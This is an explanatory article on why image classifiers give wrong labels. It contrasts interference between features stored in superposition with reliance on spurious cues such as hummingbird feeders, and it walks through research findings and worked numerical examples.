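# Interference errors and feature-reliance errors in image classifiers: how to tell them apart

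## What are the two kinds of error?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It makes a feature-reliance error when it returns the wrong label because it relies on a cue that went with that label in training but isn't part of the thing itself. An interference error is a wrong label caused by unrelated features that share space inside the network and disturb one another when they occur together.

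A hummingbird feeder is a real example of a misleading cue. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) tested four ImageNet classifiers on photographs of bees on hummingbird feeders. All four classified the photographs as "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the 1,000 labels. A feeder is fully visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%, and it appears with no other class. A network that treats a feeder as evidence for a hummingbird therefore does better in training than one that ignores it.

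As an invented example of the other mechanism, interference, suppose a classifier labels a photograph of an accordion beside a tank of coral "teapot". The same network labels the accordion alone "accordion" and the coral alone "coral reef". Neither object looks like a teapot, and no teapot in the training set appeared with either one. The network represents accordions and coral with patterns of numbers that each overlap a little with its pattern for teapots, and the two small overlaps add up to produce the wrong label.

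### From pixels to a class score

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, which the network passes through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, usually replacing a negative result with zero. The neuron's output is called its activation. A layer's activations form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

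*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) traces how features build up through the layers of InceptionV1, the network that won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet competition. Its early layers respond to textures and simple patterns, its middle layers to things like eyes, leaves and water, and its last layers to combinations close to the labels themselves. The middle-layer features that make up "fireboat" are windows, a crane and water. Windows alone count more towards "streetcar" than towards "fireboat", so the label depends on what else is in the picture.

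In the last step, the network computes a score for each class, using one weight per neuron in the final layer. It multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight, adds up the products and a constant for that class, and returns the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights by comparing the scores with the correct labels, computing a penalty called the loss, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends only on the scores and the correct labels, not on what in the picture led to those scores.

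### Features, directions and shared dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as stripes, water or a floppy ear. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes detectors in InceptionV1 for curves, dog heads and wheels, among other things. It argues that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space, which is a particular mixture of neurons or, in the simplest case, a single neuron. The more strongly a picture shows the feature, the further the activation vector extends along that direction. When several features are present, the vector is approximately the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A later layer detects a feature by projecting the vector onto the feature's direction, and the result is called the feature's readout.

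This picture is a working hypothesis. Olah and colleagues called their own claims speculative, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites quantities in language models that lie along curves rather than a single direction. Even the word "feature" has no settled definition. But the hypothesis has held up well enough in vision networks to be useful, and it makes both kinds of error easier to describe.

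Features stored in perpendicular directions do not affect each other's readouts. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but it has room for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than the layer has dimensions, with some overlap between them. Some classifiers cannot avoid this overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that ResNet-18, a small and common classifier, computes all 1,000 ImageNet scores from 512 numbers. Its class directions therefore cannot all be perpendicular. The larger ResNet-50 computes the scores from 2,048 numbers, so the number of classes alone does not force overlap, although a layer may have to represent much more than classes.

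One layer of InceptionV1, for example, has a car neuron that responds to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still recover the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs do not appear in the same picture.

The arrangement works because most features are sparse, meaning absent from most pictures. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features, say anchors and bagpipes, each appear independently in 1% of pictures, and a layer has only one dimension. An anchor adds 1 to the layer's value and a bagpipe subtracts 1. A later layer that treats a positive value as an anchor and a negative value as a bagpipe is right whenever the picture contains one of them or neither. When both are present, which happens in one picture in 10,000, the value is zero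 and the later layer misses both. Sharing the dimension therefore causes 2 misses per 10,000 pictures. If the network had reserved it for anchors, it would have missed every bagpipe, which is 100 misses per 10,000 pictures.

A network can learn this tradeoff in training without anyone building it in. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on synthetic data, in one case with five features and two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more of them, in directions that were not all perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues warned that it is very unclear how far such results carry over to real networks.

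Overlap causes interference, which is a change in one feature's readout that comes from other active features. Some researchers use the word for the overlap itself. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses it that way, and adds that overlap does more harm the more the two directions point the same way, because one feature then looks like a weak activation of the other. The invented teapot error requires two overlaps of this kind.

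Features in superposition do not correspond to individual neurons, so researchers often look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary is an estimate of the network's features. For example, an SAE may split one of them into several.

### Core features and spurious cues

Superposition concerns where a network stores its features. Whether a feature is a good reason for a label depends instead on the world outside the network. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core features as those that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that are likely to occur with it but are not part of it. For example, fingers are a spurious feature for "band aid". A spurious feature that correlates with a class in the training data is a spurious cue for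 that class.

Such cues are common. Singla and Feizi took the five neurons that contributed most to each of 232 ImageNet classes and had crowd workers judge whether each neuron responded to the object or to something else. The majority chose something else for 160 of the 1,160 neurons. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes and found 4,370 core and 630 spurious class-feature pairs, so about one in eight was spurious. These studies counted features that the network uses, many of which may do no damage, since people use context too. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature "harmful" only if it can by itself trigger the class when the object is absent, as the feeder can.

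The line between core and spurious features is less clear than the counts suggest. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note that the field still has no unified definition of a shortcut, the usual term for an easy cue that misleads. Some researchers mean a feature that works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. Others mean a feature whose link to the label is not causal, or one that tiny changes to the image can disrupt. These definitions can conflict. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier that may mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of its skin. Wrinkled grey skin is part of an elephant, so it is a core feature by Singla and Feizi's test, yet relying on it is a standard example of a shortcut.

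### The errors defined

A feature-reliance error is a wrong label caused by a connection that training rewarded, in a picture where the cue and the class don't occur together. The bee on the feeder and the hairless cat are both examples, however one classifies the cat's skin. An interference error is a wrong label caused by overlap that training did not reward. In the teapot example, the overlap never helped the network recognise a teapot. It persisted because accordions and coral almost never appeared together in training, so it barely raised the training loss.

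The idea of an unrewarded connection comes from *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025). The paper describes real connections between a network's features that do not improve the loss and may make it worse. These connections arise because many features have to pass through few dimensions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports such connections in a one-layer network trained on text. Neither paper studies images, so applying the idea to photographs is an extrapolation.

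"Interference error" and "feature-reliance error" are descriptive labels, not established terms. The research behind them developed in two separate fields. Work on superposition belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, and much of it uses toy models and language models. Work on spurious correlations belongs to the study of why classifiers fail on unfamiliar data. Shi and colleagues list nine search terms for their survey of superposition, none of which mentions spurious correlations or shortcuts. In the work on spurious correlations, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) says it is unclear how networks represent spurious features in their parameters.

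The two kinds of error are easy to mix up, as one well-known example shows. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changes InceptionV1's answer to "great white shark", and pasting a larger one changes it to "baseball". Carter, Armstrong and colleagues attributed this to a "multi-use" detector that responds both to the red stitching on the ball and to the teeth and pink mouth of a shark. In Google's announcement of the work, Carter (2019) called the same error a hint of a "shortcut". But nobody has shown that baseballs appeared with sharks in the training data, and a shark's mouth is a core feature of a shark. Perhaps the two features share a detector because they look alike and rarely appear together, which would make the error closer to interference. Settling the question would require knowing whether the connection from stitching to shark ever lowered the loss.

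### Why the difference matters, and how one might test for it

Errors hidden by good average accuracy are a practical problem in medicine and elsewhere. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that spurious cues usually leave average accuracy high but accuracy on certain subgroups unacceptably low. Neuhaus and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital an image came from, and so generalised badly to other hospitals.

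The obvious way to fix a feature-reliance error is to change the training data, for instance by adding images of feeders without hummingbirds. That should not help with the teapot error, which involves no cue to rebalance. A wider layer or training that pushes the overlapping directions apart might help with that error.

The two errors also need different checks before deployment. Ordinary test accuracy does not expose the feeder problem, so a developer needs pictures that show the cue without the class, which are easy to collect for a known cue. With interference, the developer has no known cue to start from, and a network with 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs of them, too many to photograph. Looking inside the network for overlapping directions may be the only practical way to choose which pairs to test.

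If the definitions are sound, three questions should help tell the errors apart. Does the wrong label depend on several features at once, so that removing either the accordion or the coral restores the right answer? Does the error recur in other pictures with the same content, and in a second network trained from a different random seed? Does it disappear after the training data is rebalanced so that the cue no longer predicts the class?

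By definition, a reliance error should occur whenever the cue is present, recur across seeds, and diminish when the training data is rebalanced. An interference error should occur only with a combination of features, vary from seed to seed, and persist after rebalancing. These are predictions from the definitions, not measured results. The prediction about seeds looks doubtful, because Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained on similar data develop similar patterns of interference. No study appears to have applied all three tests to both kinds of error on ordinary photographs, so the evidence has to come from work on each kind separately, some of it in toy models and language models.

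## How can overlapping features produce a wrong label?

Interference is usually small, and the network filters it out. But when several features are active in the same picture, their interference can add up and produce a wrong label.

### What a readout picks up

Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, an arrow of length 1, and aᵢ the strength with which a picture shows that feature. Stevinson and colleagues write the projection of the activation vector onto vⱼ as:

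readout of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all features i other than j

The first term is the feature's own strength, and the sum is the interference. The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap between two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A feature of strength 2 whose overlap with j is 0.1 therefore adds 0.2 to the readout of j. Absent features have strength zero, so most terms in the sum are zero when features are sparse.

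The formula assumes that the network reads and writes a feature along the same direction, but a network can use two different directions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give the example of two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. A network can still read both perfectly if it reads "cat" along a direction perpendicular to "happy" and "happy" along a direction perpendicular to "cat". This works for all features at once only if there are no more features than dimensions. If there are more, some readouts must pick up other features, whichever directions the network uses.

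### How a network filters out small interference

A neuron adds a constant, called the bias, to its weighted sum and then replaces a negative result with zero, a step called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). With a bias of −0.5, a projection of 0.3 caused by interference becomes −0.2 and then 0. A projection of 1 caused by the feature itself becomes 0.5, so the neuron still detects the feature.

Negative interference on an absent feature does no harm even without a bias, because the ReLU sets the result to zero. Elhage and colleagues say this is why their small networks tended to learn negative overlaps rather than positive ones when both were possible.

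A bias that removes interference also shrinks real signals, as Shi and colleagues point out, so a faint feature can disappear along with the noise. Negative interference is no longer harmless when the affected feature is present, because it lowers a reading that should be high. The bias is also fixed, while the interference depends on what else is in the picture, so a bias large enough to cancel the interference from one overlapping feature may be too small for two.

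### A worked example with three features

The teapot error can be worked out in full with three features in two dimensions. Let T stand for teapot, A for accordion and B for coral, with these directions:

- T = (1, 0)
- A = (0.3, 0.954)
- B = (0.3, −0.954)

Each arrow has length 1. T has an overlap of 0.3 with each of A and B, which point in nearly opposite directions (their overlap is −0.82). Every readout is ReLU(projection − 0.5), and every feature that is present has strength 1.

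| Features present | Projections on T, A, B | Readouts of T, A, B | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5, 0, 0 | yes |
| A | 0.3, 1, −0.82 | 0, 0.5, 0 | yes |
| B | 0.3, −0.82, 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 | yes |
| T and A | 1.3, 1.3, −0.52 | 0.8, 0.8, 0 | yes |
| A and B | 0.6, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.1, 0, 0 | no: reports only T |
| T, A and B | 1.6, 0.48, 0.48 | 1.1, 0, 0 | no: misses A and B |

The combination of T and B gives the same result as T and A, with B in place of A. When A and B occur together without T, the model reports T and misses both A and B. A classifier that returned only the label with the highest projection would also return "teapot", because the projection is 0.6 for T and 0.18 for each of the other two.

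The wrong label here results from two separate faults. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, distinguishes interference on absent features, which can cause false positives, from interference on present features, which can cause false negatives. T is a false positive because it receives 0.3 each from A and B, and only the total passes the threshold of 0.5. A is a false negative because it starts at 1 and interference from B reduces it by 0.82, to 0.18.

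Better thresholds would fix only part of this problem. A threshold of 0.65 for T would remove the false teapot and still detect a real one. But no threshold for A can detect the accordion without also detecting one in every picture of a teapot, because the accordion's projection is 0.18 when coral is present and 0.3 when the picture contains only a teapot.

The sum of A and B is the point (0.6, 0), which is also where a faint teapot of strength 0.6 would lie. If features can vary in strength, the two pictures have the same activation vector, so every later layer produces the same output for both. Shi and colleagues describe a case with three feature directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane. When only one feature is active, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly, but when all three are equally active, they sum to zero, the same vector as an empty picture.

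### Overlap that emerges in training

Such arrangements arise by themselves in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The data consist of lists of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

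The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. Multiplying h by Wᵀ projects it onto every one of them, so each entry of x′ is a readout like the ones above, with a bias and a ReLU. The loss is the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over all features and examples

In one experiment, the network had 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions. A version without the ReLU always stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and did not store the rest, however sparse the features were. The version with the ReLU let directions overlap once features were sparse, like the smaller network described earlier. The less important features overlapped first, in opposite pairs, and then formed more complicated shapes as sparsity increased. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

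Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated this kind of experiment with equally important features, 20 dimensions and three random seeds per setting. Bal varied sparsity, the fraction of the time each feature is absent. With 40 features, none overlapped at zero sparsity, 74% did at 30%, and nearly all did at 60%. With 80 or 160 features, the shift to overlap came at a higher sparsity, around 60%. The features counted as not overlapping include some that the network had dropped, because Bal's measure gives dropped features the same score as features represented without overlap.

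The three-feature example closely resembles a result that Elhage and colleagues observed. When they trained a network with two dimensions on five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon have an overlap of 0.31 and the others have an overlap of −0.81, so T, A and B are almost exactly three of its corners, with T between the other two. The trained network had only a slight negative bias, so activating the features on both sides of a corner should produce the same false reading at that corner. This is a deduction from the geometry of a network with five artificial features.

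Real features are not independent, so Elhage and colleagues also tested features that tend to occur together, as fur, ears and eyes might in pictures of animals. The networks stored these correlated features in perpendicular directions if there was room. If there wasn't, they placed them side by side, and when room was even tighter they merged two features into one direction that represented their sum. Anti-correlated features, of which only one could be present at a time, were stored in directions that interfered, and the overlap tended to be negative.

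If image classifiers behave in the same way, their strongest harmful overlaps should be between features that rarely occurred together in training. The features for accordions and coral, for example, might plausibly have nearly opposite directions. Overlap can be useful between features that often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found this for words such as "December" and "Christmas". The paper adds that the overlap helps less reliably when the correlations in new data differ from those in training.

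### What compressed sensing guarantees

Mathematicians had long studied a closely related problem called compressed sensing, which is to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list of weighted sums. In a neural network, the long list would be the strengths of all the features and the short list the activations.

Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, proved that the list can be recovered if it has few enough non-zero entries and every small set of directions behaves almost as if its members were perpendicular, a property known as restricted isometry. The method picks the list that fits the measurements and has the smallest sum of absolute values. It recovers the list exactly if the measurements are exact. If they contain noise, the error is at most a constant times the size of the noise, and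 that constant is about 8.8 in one of the cases they worked out. Random directions in d dimensions almost always satisfy restricted isometry if the number of active features is below a constant times d / log(m/d), where m is the total number of features.

This explains why superposition can work, but it does not guarantee that a trained classifier reads its features correctly. One reason is that the classifier's directions may not satisfy the second condition. The directions in the three-feature example do not, because A and B are nearly opposite. Given the point (0.6, 0), the search would compare a teapot of strength 0.6 with an accordion and coral of strength 1 each. It would choose the teapot, because 0.6 is smaller than the other pair's sum of 2, and so make the same mistake as the simple readout.

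The other reason is that a layer makes one projection per feature and applies a bias and a ReLU, rather than carrying out a search. To get every combination of k active features right, a search needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k. Garg and colleagues proved that a single projection needs nearly k², even with the bias and ReLU. Their proof uses the same principle as the teapot error. If the layer is too narrow, there is always some feature that k others each overlap by more than 1/k, all with the same sign. If that sign is positive, activating those k features together produces a reading above 1, as high as the feature itself would produce.

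Far fewer dimensions are needed if some combinations may fail. Vompa shows that when directions are chosen at random, a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough to read any given combination correctly with high probability. This is because random overlaps have mixed signs and mostly cancel out, adding up in full only in unlucky combinations.

False detections quickly become more common as more features are active at once. A rough calculation can use 1,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, matching ResNet-18's numbers of classes and final-layer dimensions, with the same threshold of 0.5. Two directions then typically overlap by about 0.04. With five features active at full strength, about 0.02% of combinations produce at least one false detection. The share rises to about 3% with eight features and about 40% with twelve. ResNet-18's directions are not random, and training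 adapts them to combinations that occur often in the training data, so these figures are a poor guide to its actual error rate. But they show that a layer can represent nearly all combinations of a few features correctly and still fail on particular ones.

Networks with several layers may separate overlapping features better than a single projection can. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, a common type of network, can carry out a step-by-step search similar to those used in compressed sensing. A classifier might therefore separate some features in its middle layers, but each class score still comes from a single projection.

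### Why training barely penalises a rare failure

A threshold of 0.65 would have removed the false teapot, so why would training not find it? Training lowers the average loss, in which every mistake counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose that teapots, accordions and coral each appear independently in a share p of the training pictures. Accordions and coral then occur together without a teapot in a share p²(1 − p). In those pictures T reads 0.1 instead of 0, which is a squared error of 0.01, so the false teapot adds this much to the expected loss:

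0.01 × p²(1 − p)

For p = 10% this is 0.00009, and for p = 1% it is about 0.000001. Making the features ten times rarer makes the penalty about a hundred times smaller.

Removing the error also has a cost, because a higher threshold weakens the reading of real teapots. Suppose that T should read 0.5 when a teapot is present and 0 when it is not, and that training can change only T's threshold. Adding up the squared errors over all eight combinations of the three features, each weighted by its probability, gives the threshold with the lowest expected loss:

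| Share of pictures with each feature | Pictures with both A and B, per million | Best threshold for T | Reading of T when only A and B are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40,000 | 0.620 | 0 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.563 | 0.037 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.507 | 0.093 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.501 | 0.099 |

If each feature appears in 20% of the pictures, training removes the false teapot completely. If each appears in 1%, the best possible threshold removes only 7% of it, because pictures with a teapot alone are about 100 times as common as pictures with an accordion and coral but no teapot. More training data with the same proportions would not change this. The calculation is simplified, because a real network can also move its directions and image classifiers normally use a different loss. But any loss that averages over training pictures gives a rare combination little weight.

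Elhage and colleagues make the same point about their toy model by splitting its loss according to the number of active features. As sparsity approaches 100%, almost all of the loss comes from examples with at most one active feature, where no two active features can interfere with each other.

Training still responds to interference in general. If a layer represented 10,000 features, each present in 1% of pictures, an average picture would activate 100 of them. Some interference would then occur in every picture, so keeping it low would reduce the training loss. But any particular pair of features would appear together in only one picture in 10,000 if they were independent, and even less often if they tended not to co-occur.

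Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that captures this difference. It multiplies the overlap of two features by how often both are active and by the average product of their strengths when they are. In the example, A and B have an overlap of −0.82 and, at p = 1%, are both active in one picture in 10,000, so their score is −0.000082. Two features with an overlap of only −0.00082 that were both active in one picture in ten would get the same score, although their interference would be far too weak to change a label. Costa and Tolooshams therefore recommend looking at the three factors separately. They tested the measure mainly on sparse autoencoders trained on a language model, and they caution that it does not by itself show whether an interaction is harmful.

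Rarity also slows learning. Bal trained networks that had as many dimensions as features, so the features didn't need to overlap. At 99% sparsity, about 82% of the features still appeared to overlap after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, none did. Each feature was present in only one example in 100, so training rarely provided a signal to correct its direction. Two such features appear together in one example in 10,000, so a correction that depends on seeing both would occur 100 times less often.

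## How does reliance on a misleading cue produce errors?

Interference errors persist because training barely penalises them. Feature-reliance errors have the opposite origin: training strengthens the connections that cause them.

### Why training rewards any predictive cue

A network can lower its loss by using anything in a picture that helps predict the label. Suppose it sorts pictures into two equally common classes. A core feature points to the right class in 90% of pictures, and so does a background cue, and their errors are independent. Classifiers are normally trained with cross-entropy loss, and guessing gives a loss of 1 bit per picture here. A network that uses only the core feature can reach 0.47 bits at best. A network that uses both can assign 99% probability to the class they point to when they agree, which happens in 82% of pictures, and 50% to each class when they disagree.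 Its average loss is then 0.26 bits.

Even an ideal classifier would therefore use this cue. If the core feature were always right, a network could do equally well without the cue. Yet networks often rely on redundant cues too. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 test by Shah and colleagues in which every picture joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class always had a 0 and a car, and the other a 1 and a truck, so either half was enough to label every picture correctly. All the networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks and combinations of several networks did the same.

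### Why easy cues win

Researchers usually call this behaviour shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a review by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, describes it in computer vision, language processing and biological brains. Later work has tried to explain which cues become shortcuts.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data with two features and amplified one to make it more available. They compared each network with the statistically best classifier, so that justified use of a cue did not count as bias.

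When both features predicted the correct label 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature, the networks relied too much on the shortcut, even though it predicted the correct label only 85% of the time. This bias grew with the number of layers. It was small in purely linear networks and larger in networks with ReLUs.

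Hermann and colleagues also analysed a simplified two-layer network mathematically. A linear network has no bias towards available features. A ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger a²μ², where a is the feature's availability and μ rises with its predictivity (1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time, 1.04 for 85%). The ReLU network is therefore more sensitive to the 85% cue than to the 90% core feature once the cue is about 1.24 times as available. The proof relies on several approximations, so this number illustrates the tradeoff but can't be used to predict where a real network would switch.

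A cue's size in a picture can make it more available. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class, and the network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable cue. Backgrounds may be such common shortcuts because they usually fill more of the picture than the object does. In photographs of land birds and water birds, making the background more predictive lowered accuracy on birds shown against mismatched backgrounds far more than it would for an ideal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy again.

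Smoothness may also make a cue more available. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks relied on a few low-frequency components (gradual changes across the image), although fine detail predicted the labels better. The networks could learn the fine detail when the training set contained no competing low-frequency cue. However, availability and predictivity are not fully separate. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which measures availability differently, a cue became more available as its correlation with the label rose.

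The amount of training data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The cost of a rule is then:

cost = L + N × D

Here L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training pictures, and D is the number of extra bits per picture that the rule needs compared with the best possible prediction. In an invented example, a background rule has L = 1,000 and D = 0.3, and a rule based on the object's shape has L = 10,000 and D = 0.05. The background rule needs fewer total bits below 36,000 pictures, and the shape rule needs fewer above that.

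Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits that also carried a colour and a small watermark. With little data, networks relied on colour, which was easy to learn but less reliable than shape. With more data, they switched to shape. In another setting, the watermarks predicted the label better than shape did but required the network to memorise many patterns. In that setting, networks switched from shape to the watermarks as data increased. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. More data therefore removes a shortcut only when the core feature is the better predictor, and it can introduce a new one when it isn't. The theory assumes that a network uses one kind of feature at a time, but the trained networks shifted gradually.

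### When a cue becomes harmful

Neuhaus and colleagues, who reserve the word "harmful" for a cue that can trigger the class by itself, describe two forms of harm.

In a spurious class extension, the classifier applies a label to pictures that show the misleading cue but not the object the label names. In tests, networks labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala".

A spurious shared feature is a cue that appears in two classes, but more often in one of them. In ImageNet, jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, and are more common with fireboats. Classifiers trained on these pictures therefore label many fountains "fireboat". Training penalises these mistakes, but it more often rewards associating jets with fireboats. Suppose 300 fireboat pictures and 100 fountain pictures contain a jet. A network that relied only on the jet would be right on 75%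 of them by always answering "fireboat".

The two forms can occur together. The classifier labels a feeder with no bird as a hummingbird, but the feeder also has parts that imitate flowers, which are associated with both hummingbirds and bees. In the photographs of bees on feeders, the feeder is a strong enough cue that the classifier predicts "hummingbird" instead of "bee."

In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced this kind of override. They generated photorealistic pictures of four dog breeds and paired each breed with a background in 97% of one training set and 87% of another. In the test pictures, each breed appeared against a background that had been paired with a different breed in training. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training classified 66% to 72% of the test pictures correctly, depending on the pairing, compared with 25% by chance. Some of the mistakes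 may come from the difficulty of telling the breeds apart, but Lynch and colleagues also found signs of reliance on the background in the wrong answers.

### How Neuhaus and colleagues found harmful cues

Because nobody can guess every cue that a network has learned from over a million pictures, Neuhaus and colleagues began with the network's internal activations. They used a version of ResNet-50 trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because the features of such networks are clearer when visualised.

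For each class, one study calculated how much each neuron in the final layer contributed to the score. It then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to these contributions across the class's training pictures. One component for "hummingbird" picked out the pictures with feeders.

To see what a component responded to, the researchers altered a plain grey image to increase that component's contribution. If the result showed a feeder but no bird, and the network confidently labelled it "hummingbird", the feeder was probably a harmful cue. One researcher inspected ten components per class this way, along with the training pictures that activated each one most, which took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. A second person then checked the results, leaving 322 cues in 233 classes.

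That is about half the 630 spurious class-feature pairs in *Salient ImageNet*'s extended dataset, mainly because the criteria for the new count were stricter. But *Salient ImageNet*'s method missed the feeder, because the five neurons it examined for hummingbirds responded to much the same thing.

Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that showed a cue without its class. They ranked the 9 million pictures in a public collection by how strongly each activated a component, and checked the top 625. For "freight car", 179 of these showed no freight car but received that label from all four classifiers. Three of the four had not been used to find the cue, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one network.

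They used such searches to build a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. For each class, they measured how often a classifier assigns the class a higher probability for a genuine picture of it than for a picture of the cue alone. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table shows the average over the 100 classes. ImageNet-21k is a larger dataset with about 21,000 labels.

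| Classifier | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Score on Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |

ConvNeXt-L is more accurate than ViT-B but more easily misled, so accuracy is a poor guide to reliance on cues. Training on ImageNet-21k reduces this reliance, perhaps because that dataset has separate labels for some of the cues, including bird feeders and flags, but the classes "flagpole" and "bookshop" remain strongly affected. The scores do not measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because the test set includes only photographs that at least two of the four classifiers had already mislabelled.

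*Corner Cases* (2025) created pictures of cues by painting the object out of ImageNet photographs. It then used how well a ConvNeXt model still recognised each class to identify highly spurious classes, including snorkel, bobsled and volleyball.

### Objects without their usual cue

The opposite error occurs when the object is present but its usual cue is missing. A classifier that relies on water to recognise ducks may miss a duck on grass. Both errors come from the connection between the cue and the class, which makes the class score too high when the cue appears without the object and lower than usual when the object appears without the cue.

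Singla and Feizi looked for this second kind of dependence by adding noise to parts of a picture. ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.4% of their pictures of drakes. Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points when they added noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when they added it to a core region, such as the bird's head. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, adding noise to a spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than adding noise to some core feature did.

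Across all classes, noise on the core regions did about as much damage as noise on the spurious regions. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* criticized that comparison because the two measurements used different pictures and the core and spurious regions could overlap. It therefore added noise either to the object or to everything else in the same pictures. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training was 52% accurate when the surroundings were noisy and 12% accurate when the object was, so the object mattered much more, although the surroundings still mattered.

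The paper summarises such results in one number. If C is the accuracy with noisy surroundings, B the accuracy with a noisy object, and m the average of the two, then:

relative core sensitivity = (C − B) / (2 × the smaller of m and 1 − m)

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a network with that average, so a network doesn't score higher just because it tolerates noise. The ResNet-50 scores 0.62. Among 42 existing networks, convolutional ones like ResNet averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23, which suggests that transformers relied more on the surroundings.

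However, noise makes a photograph unnatural, which may cause errors for other reasons. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, avoided this problem by using unaltered ImageNet photographs. Within each of the 357 classes that had a known spurious feature, they ranked pictures by how strongly each one activated the neurons for those features. They then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test pictures. For all 89 networks they tested, accuracy was 10% to 30% lower when the cues were missing.

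In 15.7% of the classes, the networks did worse when the cue was present. For "car wheel", where the cue is the body of a car, average accuracy was 54.2% lower on the pictures with the strongest cues. A car body is evidence for a wheel, but stronger evidence for one of ImageNet's several car classes. Wang and colleagues call this a spurious feature collision, and they found that 63.8% of the spurious features they studied were also core features of another class. These collisions closely resemble the shared features described by Neuhaus and colleagues.

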